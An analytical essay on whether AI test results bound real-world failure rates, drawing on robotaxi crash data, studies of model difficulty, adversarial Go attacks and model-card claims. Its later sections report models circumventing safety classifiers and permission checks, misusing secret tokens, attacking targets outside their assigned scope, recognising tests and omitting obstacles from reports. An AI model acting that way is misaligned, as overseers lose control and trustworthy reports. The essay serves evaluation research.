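On 20 April 2026, in heavy rain, an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into floodwater, which washed it into a creek. The car had detected the flooded road but carried on at a lower speed (Navarro and Clayton, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). The road had a 40 mph limit (ABC13, *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, 2026). In its recall filing, Waymo said the fault occurs on faster roads, where its cars "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane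 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, but did not yet have a permanent fix (The Next Web, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*, 2026).

On a dry day, San Antonio is not obviously harder to drive in than San Francisco. Waymo's cars had probably seldom encountered deep water before, as more than a third of their earlier driving was in Phoenix, in a desert. But the accident could be explained entirely by more miles. Waymo had driven over 220 million by the end of March, so a fault that appears once in 200 million miles would be expected by then wherever the cars drove. One accident can't show that the rate went up. The speed of the road is more informative, because slowing down without stopping might be a sensible way to avoid being hit from behind on a fast road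 when there is no flood ahead.

### Are freeways easier than city streets?

A freeway is easier than any street in San Francisco in the sense that there is less to watch. It has no crossings, hardly any pedestrians, and traffic that all goes the same way. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes hard needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 61 metres from 65 mph. A robotaxi that can't make sense of a situation can usually stop and wait for help on a city street, but stopping in a fast freeway lane is dangerous.

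Waymo doesn't treat freeways as easier than city streets. It began carrying the public on freeways only in November 2025, five years after its first driverless service. In Dallas, it opened city streets first and called driverless freeway testing "the final step" before offering freeway routes to riders. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough freeway miles to compare its crash rate there with that of human drivers. On city streets, human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If their freeway rate were the same, Waymo would need to drive about 14 million freeway miles without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was lower. It would probably need more, because people crash less often per mile on freeways.

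The city-street crashes do give a hint of what to expect:

| Injury crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| With pedestrians or cyclists | 158 | 16 |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| All others | 293 | 64 |
| Total | 1,024 | 183 |

Intersections, pedestrians and cyclists account for 55% of the human crashes but only 17% of Waymo's. Without them, driving would be much safer for people but only slightly safer for Waymo, whose advantage would shrink from 82% to 67%. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, a type that also happens on freeways, at higher speeds. These include crashes in which someone else runs into the Waymo, so better software can prevent only some of them. The mix of crashes on a freeway will differ in other ways too, so these figures are not a forecast,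 but they suggest that freeways are easier for people mostly because they lack hazards that Waymo's cars already handle well.

### Emptier roads in 2020

A road can also become easier when there is less traffic, as happened across the United States in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. According to NHTSA, Americans drove 11% fewer miles than in 2019, and police-reported crashes fell by 22%. But deaths rose from 36,355 to 38,824, and deaths per 100 million miles driven rose 21%, from 1.11 to 1.34. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 for this rate since 2014, so the increase in 2020 spanned most of that range.

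In 2020, crashes per mile fell by about an eighth but deaths per mile rose by a fifth, so whether it was a safer year to drive depends on which measure is used. The most likely reason for the rise in deaths is that people changed how they drove. Lighter traffic let them go faster, and deaths in speeding-related crashes rose by 17%. Deaths in drunk-driving crashes and deaths of people without seat belts each rose by 14%. Some of the change may instead have come from who was driving, if cautious people stayed at home more than reckless ones did. Either way, a calculation that kept the 2019 mix of drivers and their 2019 behaviour, and only reduced the traffic, would have missed the rise in deaths per mile.

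Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, but its crash rates include crashes that speeding drivers cause. A city with light traffic may therefore reduce those rates less than expected. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night than during the day, even though traffic is much lighter.

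## Do AI systems fail most on what people find hard?

The dominance theorem needs monotone failure, a premise about what is hard for the system, but developers usually know only what is hard for people. Waymo's crash rates barely followed human crash rates from city to city. With language models, researchers can compare difficulty question by question, because people and models can attempt the same questions.

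### Errors at every level

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which appeared in Nature. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, with release dates from 2020 to 2023, on five kinds of task:

| | Task | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
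| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within some distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's ratings |
| Transformations | Reformat or edit a text, such as an agenda | Amount of text and editing |

To put all five on one scale, the researchers asked people, mostly non-experts, what they expected to get wrong. A score of 35 means that people expect the average person to fail 35% of the time. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and adding two numbers of 20 or more digits scores 99. The researchers gave the models each question in 15 phrasings and sorted the replies into correct, wrong and avoidant (no real answer).

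Every model's accuracy fell as difficulty rose. But the models also made errors on the easiest questions, where no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy. The one exception was GPT-4 on science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Elsewhere, GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. It also hardly ever avoided a question, so it gave wrong answers to many questions that older models had avoided.

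This means easy questions aren't necessarily safe, but it doesn't contradict monotone failure. The theorem allows any error rate on easy questions that is no higher than the rate on hard ones, and the averages meet that condition. A less well-known result comes closer to violating it. Some phrasings led to fewer errors on hard questions and more on easy ones, so accuracy didn't follow the average trend. A test that used only such phrasings could give a bound that is too low.

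In a second study, participants often accepted wrong answers as correct. This mistake was rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

The easy end of the scale is also not always very easy, since some of the benchmarks consist largely of questions most people can't answer. The models are now several generations old. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and warned that these might behave differently.

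### Where the gap has narrowed

On some measures, newer models' difficulties match people's more closely. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven kinds of confusing sentence by how often people and models misunderstood them. Larger models' rankings were closer to the human one. OpenAI's o4-mini had a rank correlation of 0.929, equivalent to swapping two pairs of neighbours in the human ranking. The main remaining difference was that models had more trouble with garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader into a wrong interpretation (for example, "The old man the boat").

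Newer models have also got much better at questions that people find hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, an open-weight model, solved 47% of the puzzles with three correct judgments and 18% of those with none. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles with none, and the researchers could find no single reason why. This improvement makes human difficulty a less useful guide to where the remaining errors are.

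Some of those errors are on things most people find easy. A word-puzzle study, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), found that 83% of human solvers got the word "loll", while the models missed it 98% of the time. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answer correctly with "lantern", but that GPT-4o often gets wrong by answering "torch". These are selected examples, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

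*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found a more systematic difference on the six topics that were hardest for models. Five French speakers did gradually worse from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to random guessing at every level. The researchers suggest that how difficult a question is for a model may depend on how much the model's training data contained about the topic. If so, an easy question about an obscure product could be harder for the shop's agent than a complicated one about a famous product.

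*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reviewed studies in which language models marked pupils' short answers. Items on which human markers disagreed weren't necessarily hard for models, and models had trouble with some items that humans marked consistently. The review advises against using agreement between human markers to predict how a model will behave.

Other models aren't a reliable guide either. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 recent models on everyday questions with a hidden catch, such as that walking to the car wash leaves the car at home. The weaker open-weight models tended to fail on the same questions, but each of the five least similar pairs of models included Claude Opus 4.7. So a developer who learned what is hard from other agents, as the shop's developer did, could be wrong about a new one.

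### Simple questions and long reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better on most hard problems, but the extra steps sometimes hurt their performance on simple ones. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added up to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities or lines of computer code to questions whose answer was always two, such as "You have an apple and an orange. Calculate how many fruits you have".

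They either told the model how much to reason, or sampled five answers to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones. When the questions included irrelevant probabilities, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, whichever method they used. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only in the comparison of short and long answers. The long reasoning may have caused R1's errors, or R1 may have written more when it was already going wrong. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier.

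Another version used trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. In tests with a set amount of reasoning, adding distractions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because the distractions hid the resemblance. Most people would call the question with distractions harder, so this result reverses the expected order.

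Gema and colleagues designed these questions to produce failures, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant sentences, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Across 15 tests of safety-related attitudes, the trends were mostly flat or noisy as reasoning got longer. The clearest exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which expressed willingness to be switched off in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with a lot.

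*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of short and long answers on harder tasks. Without distractions, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks, including one that simulates customer service for a shop, and less accurate on two others. With distractions, they were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. The tests with distractions are closer to the agent's real work, since customers' messages are full of irrelevant detail, but this result too could arise because harder questions lead to both longer answers and more errors.

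*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to graduate economics problems, which lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. The drop was 21 points after excluding problems that a model usually got wrong without the red herring. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model itself had rated easy. This may be partly because accuracy can't fall further on problems that a model already fails. The altered easy problems also weren't necessarily harder than the hard ones. Still, a model that does well on tidy easy problems may do much worse on the versions that customers would write.

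### The argument over Apple's puzzles

The most widely discussed experiment of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). It used puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3, using 25 attempts at each size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and every model failed on the largest ones.

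Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed on a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. In that puzzle, three actors and their three agents must cross a river in a two-person boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

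*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that many of the failures came from the experiment's design. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet models scored zero for not solving it. Each added disk roughly doubles the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution, and models often cut long answers short. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves instead, several models did well on 15 disks, though the trial was small. But by Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to write out the moves for at least 12 disks, and most failed before nine.

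*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when it had to write only a few moves at a time, so output length can't be the whole explanation. On River Crossing, the objection about impossible puzzles held up. Gemini solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, and had little trouble with any of the puzzles that had a boat for two. Lawsen's objections don't apply to Claude's failure with three pairs, but a model released soon afterwards seems to have overcome it.

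Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat that held three. People would probably also find that puzzle harder than the one with 100 pairs, because the bigger boat in the 100-pair puzzle allows a simple routine that only needs repeating. Difficulty for Gemini may have matched difficulty for people quite well here, but the number of pairs, the obvious measure of difficulty, was wrong. A tester who relied on it would have taken success with 100 pairs as a guarantee of success with five.

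### A weak Go player that beats KataGo

The natural measure of difficulty in a game is the opponent's skill. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program purely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the attacker.

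The attacker beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by letting it build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late, and loses all of it. Most human players would see the danger. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts have learned to carry it out unaided.

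Training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, which mostly found other versions of the same trap. Go should be one of the easier settings to defend, because the program is strong and the rules are narrow.

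This doesn't mean that KataGo does badly against ordinary weak players, who don't know the trap. Suppose it loses 1% of games against the strongest players and none against amateurs who don't know the trap. If amateurs who do know it win 97% of the time, KataGo will lose more often to amateurs than to the strongest players once slightly more than 1% of amateurs know the trap. That share can rise quickly after somebody publishes the trap, without anyone getting better at Go. The shop faces the same problem with thieves who copy a message that worked for someone else.

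### Longer tasks do fail more often

The best evidence that AI systems fail more on what people find harder comes from task length. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about 110 minutes for o3 and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended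 ones, and models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The estimate comes from a fitted curve. In the version that METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

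where h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the decline. At t = h, the chance is one half. As long as β is positive, the curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it can't reveal a range in which shorter tasks fail more. It can only fit badly there.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, but rose steadily with length outside that range. Their curve can't turn downwards either, so the closest it could come to showing a reversal is a flat stretch. A developer who tested an AI on 30-minute tasks and deployed it on 2-minute ones would gain almost no safety margin.

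Outside software, success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how well 41 models did text-based tasks from the workers' own jobs. On average, the workers judged 60% of the results usable without edits. That share was only 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long, and even for one-minute tasks the fitted curve gives a failure rate of about a quarter. In roughly half of the job families, the effect of length couldn't be distinguished from zero, so the data there are compatible with short tasks failing slightly more often than long ones.

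### Why a good trend isn't enough for a bound

The trend in the averages and the failures on "loll" and the fruit are both real. They are compatible because each point on METR's curve averages over many different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. But it succeeds every time on about a third of them, fails every time on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems. When a system tried a task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by a model that assumes independent attempts.

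*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) shows something similar when the wording of a task changes slightly. On one type of instruction, GPT-5 was right 96% of the time, and got all ten variants of a task right 88% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have got all ten right only 66% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular tasks. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, was right 83% of the time but got all ten variants right only 40% of the time.

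Safety claims also concern much rarer failures than a 50% horizon does. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the possibility that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. If that chance were exactly constant, the 59-minute horizon would imply horizons of about 51 seconds at 99% success and five seconds at 99.9%. METR's formula, fitted to the two measured horizons, gives 38 and four seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

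A small group of easy but troublesome requests can therefore break the shop's bound while the trend still looks right. Take the earlier mixes, with 20% routine, 30% awkward and 50% hostile requests in the test and 70%, 20% and 10% in real use. The agent fails on 1% of awkward requests and 5% of hostile ones. Routine requests now come in two sorts:

| | Share of routine requests in the test | Share of routine requests in real use | Failure rate |
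|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary orders | 99% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Gift orders | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| All routine requests in the test | | | 0.5% |
| All routine requests in real use | | | 4.1% |

In the test, the failure rate rises with difficulty, from 0.5% to 1% to 5%, and is 2.9% overall. In real use, the overall rate is 3.6%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only if routine requests fail no more often in real use than in the test. But the developer could not have foreseen the higher rate from the trend. A test of 1,000 requests would include about two gift orders, and there is a 36% chance that the agent would handle both correctly.

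A better measure of difficulty might help. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks by how much they demand of general capabilities rather than by how many people fail them. It uses the ratings to predict, with good results, whether a model will succeed on tasks from new benchmarks. But high overall accuracy wouldn't guarantee a useful forecast for gift orders. In the shop's test, a predictor that expected success on every gift order would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of overall accuracy.

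## What do model cards claim about tests and real use?

Like most businesses, the shop would probably license its agent's model from a lab such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It would read the model card to find out what the lab's tests mean for the shop's customers.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that developers describe each model in a page or two, stating what it was for, which uses were out of scope, and how well it had performed on which data. The paper recommended test data that covered challenging cases as well as typical ones. For a model intended for one workplace, it suggested one test on people like the staff and another on people for whom the model might work less well, such as children. Readers would then have both results and wouldn't need to infer one from the other.

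Model cards have grown much longer since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. But typical cases now get less attention, because recent models score almost perfectly on many of the older tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as the reason for using harder conversations, and it then has to explain how the results relate to normal use.

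### What "not representative" leaves open

OpenAI built Astra's main content-safety test from conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well. It warns that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI doesn't say that the real rates are lower, though many readers will take the warning to mean that.

The developer could truthfully print OpenAI's warning about either of the shop's first two agents, but only Agent A failed less often in real use than in the test. In the notation used earlier, the claim that real rates are lower requires

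$$\sum_k \left(p_k^{\text{test}} - p_k^{\text{use}}\right) q_k > 0 ,$$

which means that, on balance, the system must fail more on the kinds of request that the test has too many of than on the kinds it has too few of. "Not representative" means only that the differences in the brackets aren't all zero.

OpenAI's wording varies from test to test within the Astra card:

| Test | OpenAI's wording | Does OpenAI expect lower rates in real use? |
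|---|---|---|
| Challenging conversations from real use | "not representative of average production traffic" | Not stated |
| Difficult conversations with users under 18 | not "estimates of how frequently these behaviors occur" | Not stated |
| Coding tasks that tempt the model to misreport its work | "not expected to match the true rate" | Not stated |
| Conversations in which users had flagged factual errors | "much higher than the true error rates in production" | Yes |

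The last claim is new. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, described the flagged conversations only as "not a representative slice of all production traffic". By September the company was predicting which way the rates would differ.

OpenAI's prediction is nearly guaranteed to hold for the models whose answers users flagged, because every conversation in the set contains something a user reported as an error. For it to hold for Astra, whatever misled the earlier models must also be harder than average for Astra. That seems likely, because facts that are obscure to one model tend to be obscure to the next. But users can flag only the errors they notice, and Zhou and colleagues found that people often accept wrong answers. The set would therefore miss a subject on which Astra is often wrong and nobody notices. OpenAI is probably still right, because such errors would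 have to be very common to reverse the prediction.

It chose the challenging conversations in much the same way, by looking for cases that existing models handled badly, so it could have made a similar argument there.

### Better than the last model

OpenAI advises readers to use the scores to compare models, and it reports that Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all its safety evaluations. This comparison also assumes that the test requests weren't chosen because the old model failed on them. For example, an old model and a new one might each fail on 1% of requests, but on different ones. If a tester collects the requests on which the old model failed, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on hardly any, so the new model will look far safer even though the two fail equally often overall.

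OpenAI recognises part of this problem in its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. It notes that the older models' low scores are expected because the prompts were "designed to jailbreak earlier models". Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. This checks whether Astra had learned to resist only the attackers it trained against, but Astra still has the advantage of facing prompts aimed at other models.

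Google has avoided absolute rates when reporting automated content-safety results in its model cards. The November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gives them as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers are unlikely to mistake these figures for failure rates in ordinary use, but a customer still has to assume that an improvement on Google's prompts will also appear on their own.

### Tests without the safeguards

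Laboratories often test a model without the filters and monitors used with it after release. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 this way by replaying recent ordinary conversations. It expected violation rates in real use "to be lower" than those it reported, because other safeguards would stop some bad answers.

This argument is better than one based on difficult prompts, because the mix of requests stays roughly the same and the only intended change is an extra layer of protection. If that layer can only block answers, it can't create a new harmful one. But the argument also depends on the published rate being right, and OpenAI warns that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. Suppose the replay finds only half of the violations, and filters stop a third of those that would occur in real use. The rate in use would then be a third higher than the published rate, even though the filters work.

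Some safeguards instruct the model instead of blocking it, and their effect is harder to predict. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software with and without a "confirmation policy", which tells the agent when to ask the user for approval. The figures are the rates of misaligned outcomes:

| | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
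| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by 57% but Astra's by 12%. A developer who assumed the same reduction for Astra as for Sol would have predicted a rate of about 1.4%, half of what OpenAI found. Astra's rates of data exfiltration and service disruption were slightly higher with the policy than without it. Those increases may be due to chance, but they are a reason to measure a safeguard's effect instead of assuming it can only help.

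A customer also needs to know whether its own product will have the safeguard. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, but that these and other problems were "largely dealt with by updates to the claude.ai system prompt". A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts, and claude.ai is Anthropic's own chat service. A company that builds its own product on the model writes its own system prompt, so it can't count on this fix. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic found in tests that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the handling of harmful requests. That is good evidence about claude.ai, but a company using its own prompt would have to run its own test. The same goes for OpenAI's deception tests, which left out a standard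 prompt discouraging deception that OpenAI includes in all its own products.

Tests without safeguards can also cause harm. In 2026, earlier OpenAI models went beyond their assigned targets while working on very difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later wrote that, judging by retrospective testing, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. If true, that would reassure customers, but the safeguards didn't protect Hugging Face because the models were running without them. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools, including training runs and tests.

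### Results from the laboratory's own staff

OpenAI simulated Astra on employees' coding tasks and found about half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour as with Sol. It presents the result as an "additional signal about internal deployment risk", not as a direct measure of safety for outside users. It had made the same reservation about GPT-5.5.

It is unclear whether use by employees or by outside customers is the easier setting. In one flagged example, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that kept unreviewed code out of a live system. Someone who uses the same agent to build a personal website has no such systems for it to misuse. But outside users are more likely to be malicious, or to approve a command they don't understand. Neither setting is easier in every respect, so a low rate among employees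 isn't an upper bound for customers, and a high rate wouldn't show that customers face the same risk.

Anthropic also reports that its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely starting other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need many to finish a task. If every task took 200 completions, problems in 0.01% of completions could affect as many as 2% of tasks. Applying the figure to customers' tasks would therefore require converting it from completions to tasks, as well as allowing for different users.

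### One configuration for another

AI companies often sell a model in several configurations and test some less than others. OpenAI treats its results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with extra computing power used in parallel. It tests Pro separately where it judges that this setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

The premise is that the extra computing power doesn't make these failures more common. That is reasonable for many of them, but it depends on how the system uses the power. Suppose a system makes eight attempts at a task and returns one that appears to have succeeded. If the task is impossible, only an attempt that cheats can appear to succeed. A model that cheats in 1% of attempts would then return a cheating attempt about 7.7% of the time, compared with 1% for a single attempt using the same weights.

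The two models in each of Anthropic's pairs also share their weights. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is for vetted organisations that need looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest pair in the same terms. If Mythos refuses a dangerous request, it is fairly safe to assume that Fable won't fulfil it either, because Fable is the same model behind stricter filters. A refusal from Fable doesn't show that Mythos would refuse, since a filter that Mythos lacks may have blocked the request. Readers therefore need to know which model Anthropic tested, and Anthropic states this throughout the 5.1 card.

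Tests and real use can also differ in reasoning effort, which is less visible. In an August update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said it tests safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers most use, and capability at the highest, to get "an upper bound of capabilities". This upper bound, which is not a statistical one, assumes that longer reasoning never makes a model less capable. Gema and colleagues found exceptions on simple questions. The safety results describe most users, but they don't show how the models behave for the minority who choose more reasoning. For Astra, OpenAI reports several tests at maximum effort of whether the model respects restrictions, so readers can't assume that all its safety tests use the lowest setting.

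### When a laboratory refuses the inference

OpenAI is most explicit about the limits of its evidence when discussing a test on which Astra's result was perfect. ExploitGym is a benchmark of hacking exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI chose some of the hardest exercises and hid a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, where the model shouldn't look. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did.

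OpenAI reports figures of 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra on the launch page, and tells customers they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". In the card, OpenAI warns that the zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in the real world. The test covered only two planted services, in unusually difficult exercises. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to say more about these limits. The two statements are compatible, since customers can reasonably have more confidence in Astra than in Sol. But someone who reads only the launch page will see the zero without the warning.

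Another result in the card supports the warning. AISI, the British testing institute, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%), sometimes attacking open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI couldn't tell how much Astra's behavior was affected by suspecting a simulation, so the 12% may overstate what it would do to real targets. Still, Astra failed some of these runs despite a perfect score in another test of staying within bounds, and its failure rate depended heavily on the instructions.

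Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more sceptical about its own results. It had three days to test Astra and found frequent signs that the model recognised it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without refusals could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people. Those objections are fair, since real people may be harder to persuade. But Anthropic is setting aside evidence of danger, whereas OpenAI set aside evidence of safety. The objections would justify running a harder test with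 human participants more than assuming that the threshold is still some way off.

### From test results to "low" risk

Anthropic also publishes risk reports with an overall argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In its model cards, it describes how each new model changes that argument. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

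In this case, a laboratory counted failures under unusual conditions against its models in general. This was cautious, but it is hard to check because "low" isn't a failure rate and no number of clean tests corresponds to it. OpenAI's 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks are much narrower evidence, but an outsider can at least calculate a bound from them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each new model card at length, makes a similar complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz tentatively accepts that misalignment risk is still low and agrees that the newest model hasn't reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but calls such judgements "a function of vibes" and asks what score would have crossed the biology threshold. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, a laboratory could approve each one without noticing when they had become dangerous. Mowshowitz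 also disputes Anthropic's decision that the model hasn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up such work inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

OpenAI's newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), appeared in November and raises the same question about small steps. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Despite these similar results, Mowshowitz concludes that "we are losing ground", arguing that tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve. The argument has some force, but it depends on how quickly the tests are losing their value, which Mowshowitz does not measure.

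### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" provision

European rules let developers rely, to a limited extent, on one model's safety when judging another. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic lists it among the rules its compliance framework covers. For the most advanced models, signatories normally have to arrange independent testing of serious risks and give outside evaluators free access after release. The code lifts these duties for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", but the developer must still do its own assessment of that risk.

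To serve as the reference, an earlier model must have been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out, or have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

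- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

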